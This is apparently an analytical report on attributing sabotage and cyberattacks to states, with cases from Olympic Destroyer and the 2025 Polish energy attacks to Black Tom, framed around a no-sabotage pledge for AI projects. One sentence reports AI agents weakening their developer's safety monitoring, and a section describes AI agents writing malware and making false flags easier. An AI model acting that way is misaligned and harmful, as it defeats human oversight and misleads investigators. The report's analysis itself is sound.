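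### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer wiped the organisers' computers. It took down the official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print their tickets. The attack is the best-known false flag in cyber operations, and the deception depended on a small block of data that few programmers look at.

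Clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware pointed to several different authors. Part of its file-wiping code resembled that of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other fragments resembled tools used by Chinese hackers, and it spread in a similar way to NotPetya. North Korea looked like the most likely culprit after the Russian security firm Kaspersky examined the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a finished program to show which versions of the tools built it. The header exactly matched the one in an earlier Lazarus program.

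Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the code itself. According to the header, the program was built with tools from the 1990s, but the code contained features that only much newer tools could have produced. Someone had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus program into Olympic Destroyer. The firm published this finding in March 2018. Two programs can contain similar code for innocent reasons, such as their programmers borrowing from the same source, but a copied header is hard to explain except as an attempt to frame someone.

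The discovery of the forgery largely ruled out North Korea but did not identify the attacker. Two weeks after the ceremony, The Washington Post quoted US officials who said that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019) describes how Michael Matonis of the security firm FireEye traced infected documents from the same campaign to a web domain that hackers had used against US election boards in 2016. US prosecutors attributed the election operation to the GRU. In October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack and others.

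Olympic Destroyer's false flag failed because the attackers disguised the malware but did not fully separate the operation from their earlier ones. A more patient attacker might use new servers, code and staff, and researchers would then have much less chance of detecting the deception. False flags that succeeded are presumably still attributed to the wrong party.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

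The 2018 guide defines three levels of confidence in legal terms. High confidence means the evidence puts a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case against anyone else. Low confidence means more than half the evidence points one way, but significant gaps remain.

American intelligence agencies also use a broader confidence scale based on the quality of their sources. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts that scale for a private firm, ties high confidence to consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. On the agencies' scale, moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources.

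These confidence levels describe the evidence behind a conclusion and are not percentages. Words such as "likely" describe the conclusion itself, so an analyst can think with low confidence that a certain government is probably responsible. Agencies that share their evidence can also rate it differently. In a joint assessment of January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the US election, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

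A confidence rating also applies only to the statement it accompanies. High confidence that a certain group wrote some malware, for example, doesn't carry over to the claim that a president ordered its use.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The main technical account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that communicate with the grid operator, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operator could no longer control them remotely. At the heating plant, the attackers tried to erase data with a program called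 DynoWiper, but security software blocked it.

These attacks were clearly deliberate, but another one that morning was at first mistaken for an accident. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant's managers assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska opened an inquiry because it knew about the other attacks. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains why the inquiry took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the controller through which they entered, and the staff erased other logs when they reset equipment to get the plant running. Analysts recovered one important log only because an old version of a router's software kept it after a reset.

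If the smaller plant had been the only target, the contractor would probably have been blamed. Investigators of a single failed training run may face a similar situation, with a plausible culprit on site and no other victims to compare.

Investigators disagreed about who had attacked Poland. In its first report, CERT Polska concluded that one actor was behind all the attacks. It based its attribution mainly on infrastructure. The hijacked servers and routers largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had linked to Static Tundra, a group also known as Berserk Bear. Analysts connect this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska did not rate its confidence, and it acknowledged that nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to the group before.

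ESET attributed the data-wiping malware DynoWiper to Sandworm, a GRU group, with medium confidence. DynoWiper treated large and small files differently, much like a program Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the attackers spread it through the victim's network in a way typical of Sandworm. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used data-wiping malware against targets in the European Union. But Sandworm had usually acted covertly in Poland, either only spying or disguising destruction as extortion. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

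The agreement between ESET and Dragos is weaker evidence than it seems if both relied on resemblances to the same earlier attacks. CERT Polska found the similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's older programs too general to support an attribution, but it could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. ESET claimed to know only who was behind the wiper, because it had not seen how the attackers first got in. CERT Polska and ESET could both be right, because another group might have broken in and then handed over to Sandworm, as ESET says happened with some targets in Ukraine in 2025.

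On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union sided with CERT Polska. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributes the attack to Centre 16, and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* says that the centre sabotaged Polish heat and power plants. Neither document states a confidence level or mentions Sandworm. The governments may have had intercepts that identified the attacker, or they may have found CERT Polska's evidence about the servers more convincing than the resemblances in the malware. The month before, President Putin had dismissed European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks as baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

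The dispute over which service was responsible matters less for a no-sabotage pledge than it does to security firms. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 60 per cent chance that Centre 16 was responsible, a 30 per cent chance that it was Sandworm, and a 10 per cent chance that it was somebody outside Russia. The analyst is unsure which service was responsible but 90 per cent sure that the state was Russia. A finding about a government can therefore be firmer than one about a group, although the reverse is usually true. This holds only if the suspected groups answer to the same government and nobody has imitated them.

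Official accounts of the harm need checking too. The British statement warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But CERT Polska described a plant that supplies heat to about that many customers, and calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. One Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the transmission network had never been in danger.

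### From private belief to public accusation

Polish Prime Minister Tusk blamed Russia long before July. On 15 January, 17 days after the attack, he said that everything pointed to groups directly linked to the Russian services, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). CERT Polska published its first report two weeks later. Victims often assign blame early, and their allies take longer to make a formal accusation. The table shows how long Britain, the United States or the European Union took in five cases.

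| Operation | Came to light | Formal accusation of Russia | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018 | 19 October 2020 | 983 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 |
| Polish energy sites | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026 | 196 |

The SolarWinds figure leaves out the time before the intrusion was discovered. Russian spies had hidden code in updates to the American company's network software, and customers began installing those updates in March 2020, nine months before anyone noticed. If a saboteur got into an AI project the same way, the victim would have to add those months to the delay. Governments attributed the Viasat attack fastest, probably because it disabled satellite modems in Ukraine about an hour before Russian troops invaded. The timing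 made the motive plain, and after the invasion Western governments had little reason to avoid offending Russia.

Much of the delay in public attribution comes after analysts have reached a conclusion. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded with high confidence in November 2017 that the GRU created NotPetya. The White House made no public accusation until mid-February 2018. Governments may wait to protect a source, agree on a statement with allies or prepare sanctions, and some never make an accusation. A government can also complain to the culprit privately, which leaves no public date for measuring the delay.

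Private firms have fewer of these worries. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* reports that in the summer of 2016 several firms publicly blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the Democratic National Committee. American intelligence officials did not accuse Russia until 7 October, and their statement offered no evidence.

Some governments attribute cyber operations through criminal indictments. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them from 2018. An indictment can name individual officers, so it is more specific than a diplomatic statement, but the accused seldom appear in court to contest it.

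Nobody knows what share of state cyber operations leads to a public accusation. Databases such as the European Repository of Cyber Incidents rely on public reports, so they miss operations that were never discovered or that victims did not disclose. An accusation rate calculated from them would therefore probably be too high.

Governments suspect one another of cyber operations far more often than the few famous accusations suggest. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the year to May 2026, the centre dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and believed that about three-quarters of them, or about 150 or more, were linked to states. Some of those beliefs may be weakly held, but a government's silence after an AI project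 fails would still be poor evidence that it suspects nobody.

### What AI changes

AI can speed up the slowest technical part of an investigation, which is working out what unfamiliar software does. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) tests AI models on an eight-stage version of the firm's investigation of fast16, the malware that falsified nuclear simulations. In the test, models repeatedly have to revise earlier conclusions that new evidence shows to be wrong. Two of the six model families completed it, but both made real errors.

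To attribute Olympic Destroyer correctly, investigators had to abandon a plausible theory. An AI model that matched the header to Lazarus and stopped there would have reached the wrong answer sooner. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), an earlier set of tests, found that larger and newer models were generally better at analysing malware and reports on hackers. But models that reason step by step gained less from doing so than they do in mathematics and coding, perhaps because their developers had not trained them for this kind of work.

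AI can help attackers by removing the human habits that investigators look for. The Polish attacks are a small example. DynoWiper's author left out a space in the name of a Windows folder, and most copies still contained a file path from the machine that built them. Either detail could link DynoWiper to another program that shared it. At the manufacturing company, the attackers used a different program, LazyWiper, which CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote. It contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, but nothing distinctive enough to help identify the attacker.

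AI agents can take over the operator's work as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. An agent doesn't keep regular working hours or make spelling mistakes that reveal a native language, and it can write new code for each target instead of reusing old tools. It could also imitate another group's style on request, which would make false flags easier. If many groups use the same model, their programs may resemble one another, and analysts could wrongly conclude that the programs share an author.

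That campaign also gave investigators a new kind of evidence. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, and it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. A state planning covert sabotage would have good reason to avoid leaving such records with a company by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

Even when agents do the hacking, officials still choose the target, approve the operation and receive reports on the results. Outsiders learn about those decisions mainly through intercepted messages and human sources. The less an attack reveals about its operators, the more the victim depends on this kind of intelligence. A large state may be able to collect it for itself, but an AI company or a small country would usually have to get it from a friendly government.

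## How can an insider or a proxy be linked to a foreign state?

The best-known case of an insider sabotaging AI training happened at ByteDance and involves no known foreign government. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with a model-training project's code in June and July 2024. The alleged motive was anger at how the team allocated resources, which in AI research usually means time on chips. ByteDance dismissed the intern that August.

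The public heard about it in October through rumours. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, recounts social media posts claiming that the intern had planted something like a virus in the training system and caused up to $10 million of damage. Some posts said the intern had sat through meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance confirmed that it had fired the intern but called the reported losses and the claim that 8,000 chips were involved "seriously exaggerated". It said its large models were unaffected.

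ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. A company claiming damages has some reason not to understate its loss, so the sum is probably a better guide to the harm than the rumours. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. Neither the court nor the company appears to have announced a verdict.

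### Ruling out a sponsor

To win its lawsuit, ByteDance has to show that the intern changed the code and that the change cost money, but not that the intern acted alone. An investigator trying to rule out a foreign sponsor would need other evidence, such as bank records, private messages and a history of the intern's travel and contacts. A company can search its own logs and work accounts, but it usually needs the police to get access to a private phone or a bank account. If the money came from abroad, the police need help from there.

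ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect its main models. A rival state would probably have preferred to target the main models, whereas someone angry about resources had an obvious reason to target a project in the same team. The intern was also a serious researcher with a use for computing time. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that a paper the intern co-wrote on generating images won a prize at a leading AI conference that December.

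An insider with a grievance may still have a state sponsor, because intelligence services look for resentful employees to recruit. The recruiter may pose as a headhunter or a competing company.

A search that finds no sponsor makes one less likely without excluding it. Suppose an investigator starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that a foreign service was involved. Suppose also that a search of phones and bank records would expose a real sponsor 70 per cent of the time and would never invent one. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

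0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95),

or about 1.6 per cent. That is low enough for most purposes, but the result depends on the made-up 70 per cent. A careful service that paid in cash and met its agent in person would bring that figure down.

### From orders to tolerance

A government can be involved with a saboteur to different degrees. At one extreme, an intelligence officer orders a specific person to attack a specific site. An intelligence service has less control if it gives a group money or hacking tools and lets it choose its own targets. A government may only encourage attacks, by praising them or calling for more. Or it may tolerate a gang that attacks foreigners, and refuse to arrest or extradite its members.

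Investigators need different evidence to show that a state ordered, paid for or tolerated an attack. To prove an order, they usually need an intercepted message or a witness. Payments leave a trail, though cryptocurrency and cash can break it. Tolerance is the easiest to document, because the victim's government can list the requests for help that the state didn't answer, but it is the weakest evidence of who wanted the attack.

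One relationship can also involve several of these ties. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. They alleged that the officers had protected and paid criminal hackers and told them whose accounts to open. One hacker, already wanted by the United States, allegedly used the same access to make money from spam and stolen gift cards. An investigator who found only the spam could have mistaken the whole intrusion for ordinary crime.

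People with no tie to a state might attack an AI project. In early December 2026, Iran's security chief threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that some Americans who resent the data centres responded by suggesting sites in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana. Many of them were presumably joking. But if one of those sites burned down, investigators would have to consider both a foreign government that had publicly threatened such an attack and local people with their own motives. Sabotage could now also come from a developer's own AI agents, since OpenAI disclosed cases in 2026 in which its agents had misbehaved, including by weakening the company's safety monitoring.

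### Hired saboteurs in Europe

The largest body of recent evidence about proxies comes from Europe, where governments blame Russia for a campaign of arson, bombings and other sabotage that grew sharply in 2024. Moscow has repeatedly denied waging hybrid warfare (Cole, 2026, *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year*).

Researchers agree that the campaign is large but disagree on how large. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research organisation in London, found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 per cent in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

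*Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports much higher figures from the risk firm Dragonfly. The firm counted 194 incidents potentially linked to Russia in the first eight months of 2026, up 62 per cent on a year earlier. However, more than a third of these involved stray military drones from the war in Ukraine. Drones that drift off course aren't sabotage, and without them the total would be below 130.

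Over the whole war, Dragonfly counts more than 800 incidents. The Associated Press counts just over 210, because it includes only those that Western officials have linked to Russia, according to ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026). Different definitions can even produce different trends. Jones (2025), in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, but counted only four in the first half of 2025, as Small Wars Journal (2025) reports. The IISS, which uses a broader category, recorded 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025.

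After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to hired proxies. Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. The actual change may be a little smaller, because amateurs get caught more often than professionals and officers' work may go uncounted.

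Most of these helpers are unskilled. The IISS describes a large group of criminals and vulnerable people whom recruiters find online and pay by the task, a smaller group who can handle things like home-made bombs, and a few professional officers for the most important targets. Recruiters often use the messaging service Telegram. Some couriers don't know what is in the packages they carry, and some of the people convicted or arrested say they didn't know they were working for Moscow. This protects the sponsor well, because suspects who don't know who they are working for can't tell the police.

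Prosecutors have still proved the link in some cases. In October 2025 a London court sentenced Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old British man, to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a warehouse that sent supplies to Ukraine. Earl's phone still held his Telegram messages with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In July 2026 a Polish court found a Russian activist and his wife guilty of spying for Russia's FSB and taking part in a parcel-bomb plot, according to The Moscow Times' *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB* (2026).

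A trial in Stuttgart the following month ended less clearly. Three young Ukrainians were accused of posting two parcels with GPS trackers towards Ukraine in March 2025 to find out which routes a delivery company used. Nobody disputed that they had sent the parcels, but the court was not fully convinced that they had been spying for Russia (MOZ's *Prozess in Stuttgart* (2026)). It convicted one of them as an agent and acquitted the other two (ntv's *Oberlandesgericht verurteilt Ukrainer wegen Agententätigkeit* (2026)). The convicted man was sentenced to 15 months (Schurter (2026), *Russlands hybrider Krieg gegen Europa*).

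The same court did conclude that Russian organisers had used the parcels to look for later chances to commit sabotage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*. So a court can find that a state was behind a plot and still acquit people who carried out part of it. It can also convict an arsonist without deciding who paid for the fire. A government that wants to prove a pledge was broken needs a finding that the state was responsible, which a criminal trial may never produce.

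Dragonfly counted 89 arrests over 100 incidents in the Baltic states between January 2022 and August 2026, and 69 over 210 in Germany, France and Britain combined. The difference is partly due to how hard the police tried and partly due to the type of incident, because cases involving drones, ships or hacking have led to no arrests. So if a proxy corrupts an AI company's training run from another country, the police will probably have nobody to question.

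### The Starlink fire

On the night of 23 September 2026, a fire broke out beside the power equipment of a ground station for the satellite internet service Starlink at Wola Krobowska, about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. The station helps provide communications for Ukraine's army. The fire caused no major disruption.

The next day a Polish deputy prime minister said there were signs of hybrid warfare. Olech (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Starlink station fire in Poland. Possibile slowdown in Ukraine*, that this still needed evidence. On 12 October, 19 days after the fire, the minister in charge of Poland's intelligence services said Warsaw had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was behind it. By then German police had detained two Turkish citizens at Poland's request, according to The Insider's *Germany detains two suspects in arson attack on Starlink station near Warsaw* (2026).

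In early November German police arrested a third Turkish citizen, whom investigators suspect of telling the other two to start the fire (The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack* (2026)). The police seized eight mobile phones, which may be the most useful evidence in the case if they contain messages from whoever ordered the attack. Lithuanian police have linked the suspects to two men who they say set fire to Starlink equipment in Lithuania and Bulgaria.

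Investigators in several countries suspect that a Turkish gang called the Daltons carried out the arson on orders from Moscow, according to *Der Spiegel*. The Insider's *Turkey detains 85 gang members linked to Russian-ordered Starlink arson in Poland* (2026) reports that the gang recruits through social media, gives instructions in WhatsApp groups and carries out contract killings. Russia detained the gang's suspected leader in 2024 and Turkey requested extradition, but German intelligence officials say Russia instead released and protected the suspect.

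Poland therefore holds Russian intelligence responsible, but the people in custody are three Turkish suspects, none of whom had been convicted by early December. The public evidence for a Russian role is circumstantial but fairly good. A gang that lives off extortion and contract killing has no obvious reason to burn satellite equipment in three countries, so somebody probably paid for it, and Russia gains more than anyone else from cutting Ukraine's communications. If the German officials are right that Russia protects the gang's leader, then Russia at least tolerates the gang. None of this proves that Russia ordered the arson, and Poland has not published any intercept or payment record it may have.

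### When a proxy's act counts as the state's

Lawyers may disagree about whether a state is responsible for what a proxy did, even when every fact is established. Suppose a hacking gang breaks into a training cluster abroad and corrupts its checkpoints. The intelligence service of the gang's home state pays it a monthly fee, supplies it with tools, and has told it that foreign AI laboratories are welcome targets, but the gang chose this laboratory itself. Most victims could not hope to prove all of this, and even if one did, lawyers might not agree that the state is responsible.

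The usual starting point is the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The rules are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group carried it out on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. A message from an officer that named the laboratory and asked for the damage would be an instruction, but a general hint that laboratories are welcome targets probably would not.

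Without an instruction, the victim has to show control, and courts have disagreed about how much is enough. The International Court of Justice set a high standard in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had funded, armed and trained. The court held that even helping to choose the contras' targets and plan their operations would not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Under that test, the hackers' home state is not responsible for the corrupted checkpoints.

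The state might still be responsible for its own part in the attack. The same judgment found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, regardless of who was responsible for the contras' abuses. It also held the United States responsible for mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, because American personnel had paid and directly instructed the people who laid them. By analogy, supplying the gang with money and tools could be unlawful even if the attack isn't legally attributable to the state.

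The appeal judges of an international criminal tribunal set a looser test in the Tadić case of 1999, which concerned Bosnian Serb forces and their backers in Belgrade. They required only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that it funds or equips the group and also helps to plan its general activity. The state need not order each attack. The monthly fee and the tools meet the first half of that test. It is doubtful that a hint about welcome targets counts as help with planning, but regular meetings at which officers and hackers agreed on the coming months' targets probably would.

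The victim would have trouble relying on Tadić, however. In 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to use overall control to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica genocide, because it thought the test stretched the link between a state and a group too far. The Tadić judges also required specific instructions, or public approval afterwards, where the perpetrators were individuals or a loose group. Two strangers hired on Telegram would fall into that category. The law is quite simple in their case, because an officer who pays them to burn a particular building has given an instruction under Article 8, but finding that officer is difficult.

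Article 11 covers a state that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the state. The court did not think the leaders' earlier, general denunciations of the United States had authorised the seizure. Merely congratulating the hackers would not normally be enough for Article 11 to apply to their government. A state that denies breaching a pledge is very unlikely to adopt the attack as its own, so the article is of little use against covert violations.

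A state has a separate duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. In the leading case, Corfu Channel (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield. The court added that a state's control of its territory doesn't by itself prove that it knew what happened there.

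A government can't watch every server the way Albania watched its coast, so the victim should tell the gang's home state which servers the attack is coming from and ask it to intervene. If that state can easily stop the attack and does nothing, it can no longer claim it didn't know, though it would be responsible for its inaction rather than for the sabotage. Governments disagree about whether this duty to act is legally binding in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts included a version of it among its voluntary norms, and Britain has since argued that it is not yet an established legal rule for states' activities in cyberspace.

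States can agree on stricter rules among themselves, and the commission's Article 55 gives those rules priority over the general ones. The drafters of a no-sabotage pledge could make each government responsible for sabotage by any group that it pays, equips or knowingly shelters. On the facts supposed here, the gang's home state would then be in breach, and the victim would not have to show how closely that state controlled the gang. The victim would still have to prove that the state paid, equipped or knowingly sheltered it.

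## What evidence would convince other governments?

Suppose the victim's government does have proof, such as a recording of a foreign intelligence officer arranging the hacking gang's monthly fee. The recording may settle the matter inside the government, but playing it in public would show the officer's service which telephone was compromised. Dutch intelligence could watch Russian hackers through a hijacked security camera only while the Russians didn't know about it. A government that reveals such a source to prove one breach of the pledge may fail to detect later ones.

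A government can announce its conclusion and keep its evidence secret, but then other governments have to take its word, and they have reason to hesitate. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A laboratory that expects a skilled saboteur to leave no traces could make a false accusation for the same reason.

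### What the victim would have to reveal

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because inspections can expose cheating.

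Their model has two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. Let t be the chance that the watching state detects cheating, which rises as the other state opens itself to inspection. If t is below some minimum, t_min, cheating pays. If t is above some maximum, t_max, the watching state has learned so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if

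t_min ≤ t_max.

In Iraq's case, no level of openness satisfied both sides. Saddam Hussein's government kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

An inspection reveals more when other secrets are kept near what is being inspected. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors can verify a ban on making bomb fuel without seeing much else. To verify that nobody is turning existing fuel into bombs, they might have to search many military bases, where they could see unrelated secrets.

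To prove that somebody sabotaged a training run, the company would have to show what happened at each step and what should have happened, which would mean sharing its logs and code. A rival would learn from the logs how many chips the company used and how it adjusted the settings during training. The code contains the methods that competitors most want to copy. The saboteur would also learn from the logs and code which checks missed the tampering and which one caught it.

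Tampering with a chip may be easier to prove discreetly if the designer cooperates. To show that someone had swapped two cells, the designer could release the layout of those cells and their neighbours and keep the rest secret.

Arms control requires the suspect to admit inspectors, whereas a no-sabotage pledge would require the victim to admit them while the suspect's intelligence service stayed closed. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never reports cheating that didn't happen. Investigators of a stalled training run can't rule out false alarms, so other governments would probably want to see more than the model suggests.

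The company could limit what it reveals by letting a few outside experts repeat the disputed part of the training in its own building and publish only whether the results matched. To show sceptics that it had not doctored the code or data for the repeat, it could deposit hashes of both with an outside organisation before the original run began, without revealing the files. That might satisfy friendly governments, but a hostile one could still object to the choice of experts.

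### What the rules require

No treaty specifies how much evidence an accuser must show. The closest thing to a rule is a set of voluntary norms that experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on at the United Nations in 2015. Under norm 13(b), states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The experts added that states should substantiate accusations against other states, and that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2021) repeated these points and advised states to consider any consultations with the other governments involved.

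The experts did not specify who should see the evidence. Western governments generally hold that they need not publish it. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state has no legal duty to reveal its evidence before it responds, according to Just Security. He conceded that a state might still reveal it because of political pressure or because it wants other states to join in a condemnation. Britain's attorney general took the same view of the law in 2018. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists at least ten governments that agree.

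The European Union offers a procedure rather than published proof. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records its delegate saying that the 27 member states pool what they know before deciding how to respond, and that one option is to name a culprit. Pooling should catch some mistakes, though fewer if most members rely on the same few intelligence services.

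Russia and China put more weight on substantiating accusations. In 2018 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution, with China among the co-sponsors, whose own list of norms included a demand that accusations be substantiated. China's foreign ministry often answers accusations of hacking by asking for sufficient evidence. Cuba's delegate raised a similar concern at the July 2026 meeting, complaining of "politically motivated false attributions". A guilty government can benefit from demanding evidence, because the accuser may lose a source by providing it, but an innocent government would make the same demand.

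The American law professor Eichensehr (2020) proposes a legal duty for accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim, without requiring full disclosure. This could work for malware, because several organisations often hold their own evidence, which is why CERT Polska, ESET and Dragos were able to disagree about who attacked Poland's energy sites. But only the company running a training run has its code, data and logs, so anyone checking a claim of sabotage would depend on what the company chose to release.

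### China's accusation against the NSA

On 19 October 2025, China accused the United States of hacking its National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to AFP's *China says US waged cyberattacks on national time centre* (2025), the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, said on WeChat that it had "irrefutable evidence" against the NSA.

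The ministry alleged that the agency had exploited the messaging service of an unnamed foreign phone brand in 2022 to steal information from the centre's staff, then used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" on its internal networks (Fortune, 2025). In a technical report, China's national computer emergency centre likened one of the tools to an NSA program that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The United States did not admit to the operation.

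An American official would have many reasons to question this accusation: it came from an intelligence service, no outsider had examined the centre's computers, and anyone can imitate leaked code. But a Chinese official could raise similar objections to many Western accusations. For instance, when Britain blamed a Russian intelligence unit for the attacks on Poland, it did not say how confident it was.

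The charge of spying is plausible, because the NSA exists to collect foreign intelligence and China's army needs accurate time. The ministry warned that damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and the power supply, but it did not report any such damage. So even if every technical detail is correct, the case would not show a breach of a pledge that forbids only sabotage.

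### Black Tom

The United States once proved covert sabotage to an international tribunal, but it took almost 23 years. Early on 30 July 1916, about 900 tonnes of munitions exploded at Black Tom, a railway terminal in New York harbour. The munitions were bound for Germany's enemies in the First World War, in which the United States was still neutral. The police arrested officials of the railway, storage and barge companies that used the site. Nix recounts that the authorities at first seemed to agree that foreign saboteurs were not to blame. An accident was a reasonable first guess, because explosives on a crowded pier can catch fire through carelessness.

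In 1922 the United States and Germany set up a Mixed Claims Commission to settle claims from World War I. It had one member from each country and an American umpire, who decided when they disagreed. *1939* (2013), a short account of the arbitration, explains that because the United States had been neutral when the damage occurred, it had to prove that the German government or its agents had caused it. The wartime head of British naval intelligence helped the claimants' lawyers by giving them German telegrams that his staff had decoded. Because the war was long over, disclosing the telegrams no longer did Britain much harm.

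On 16 October 1930 the commission ruled for Germany. It accepted that Lothar Witzke, a German agent, had admitted to the attack in conversations in Mexico, but thought the admission was most likely a false boast. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Proskauer Lecture 2023* (2023), it also made a point of affirming the good faith of Germany's representatives.

Soon afterwards Paul Hilken, who had worked with the saboteurs in Baltimore, came forward with an old magazine that contained a secret message. Another agent, Fred Herrmann, had written it in 1917 with lemon juice and coded pinpricks, according to *The Explosion and the Testimony*. Herrmann referred to the attack on the "Jersey City Terminal", meaning Black Tom, and asked for $25,000 to help pay for another attack. Hilken had made the writing visible at the time with a hot iron, and it was still legible.

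The two sides' experts disagreed about whether this seemingly perfect evidence was genuine, and in December 1932 the commission again ruled for Germany. The Americans then argued that Germany had won by fraud. A year later the commission decided it had the power to reopen a case on that ground.

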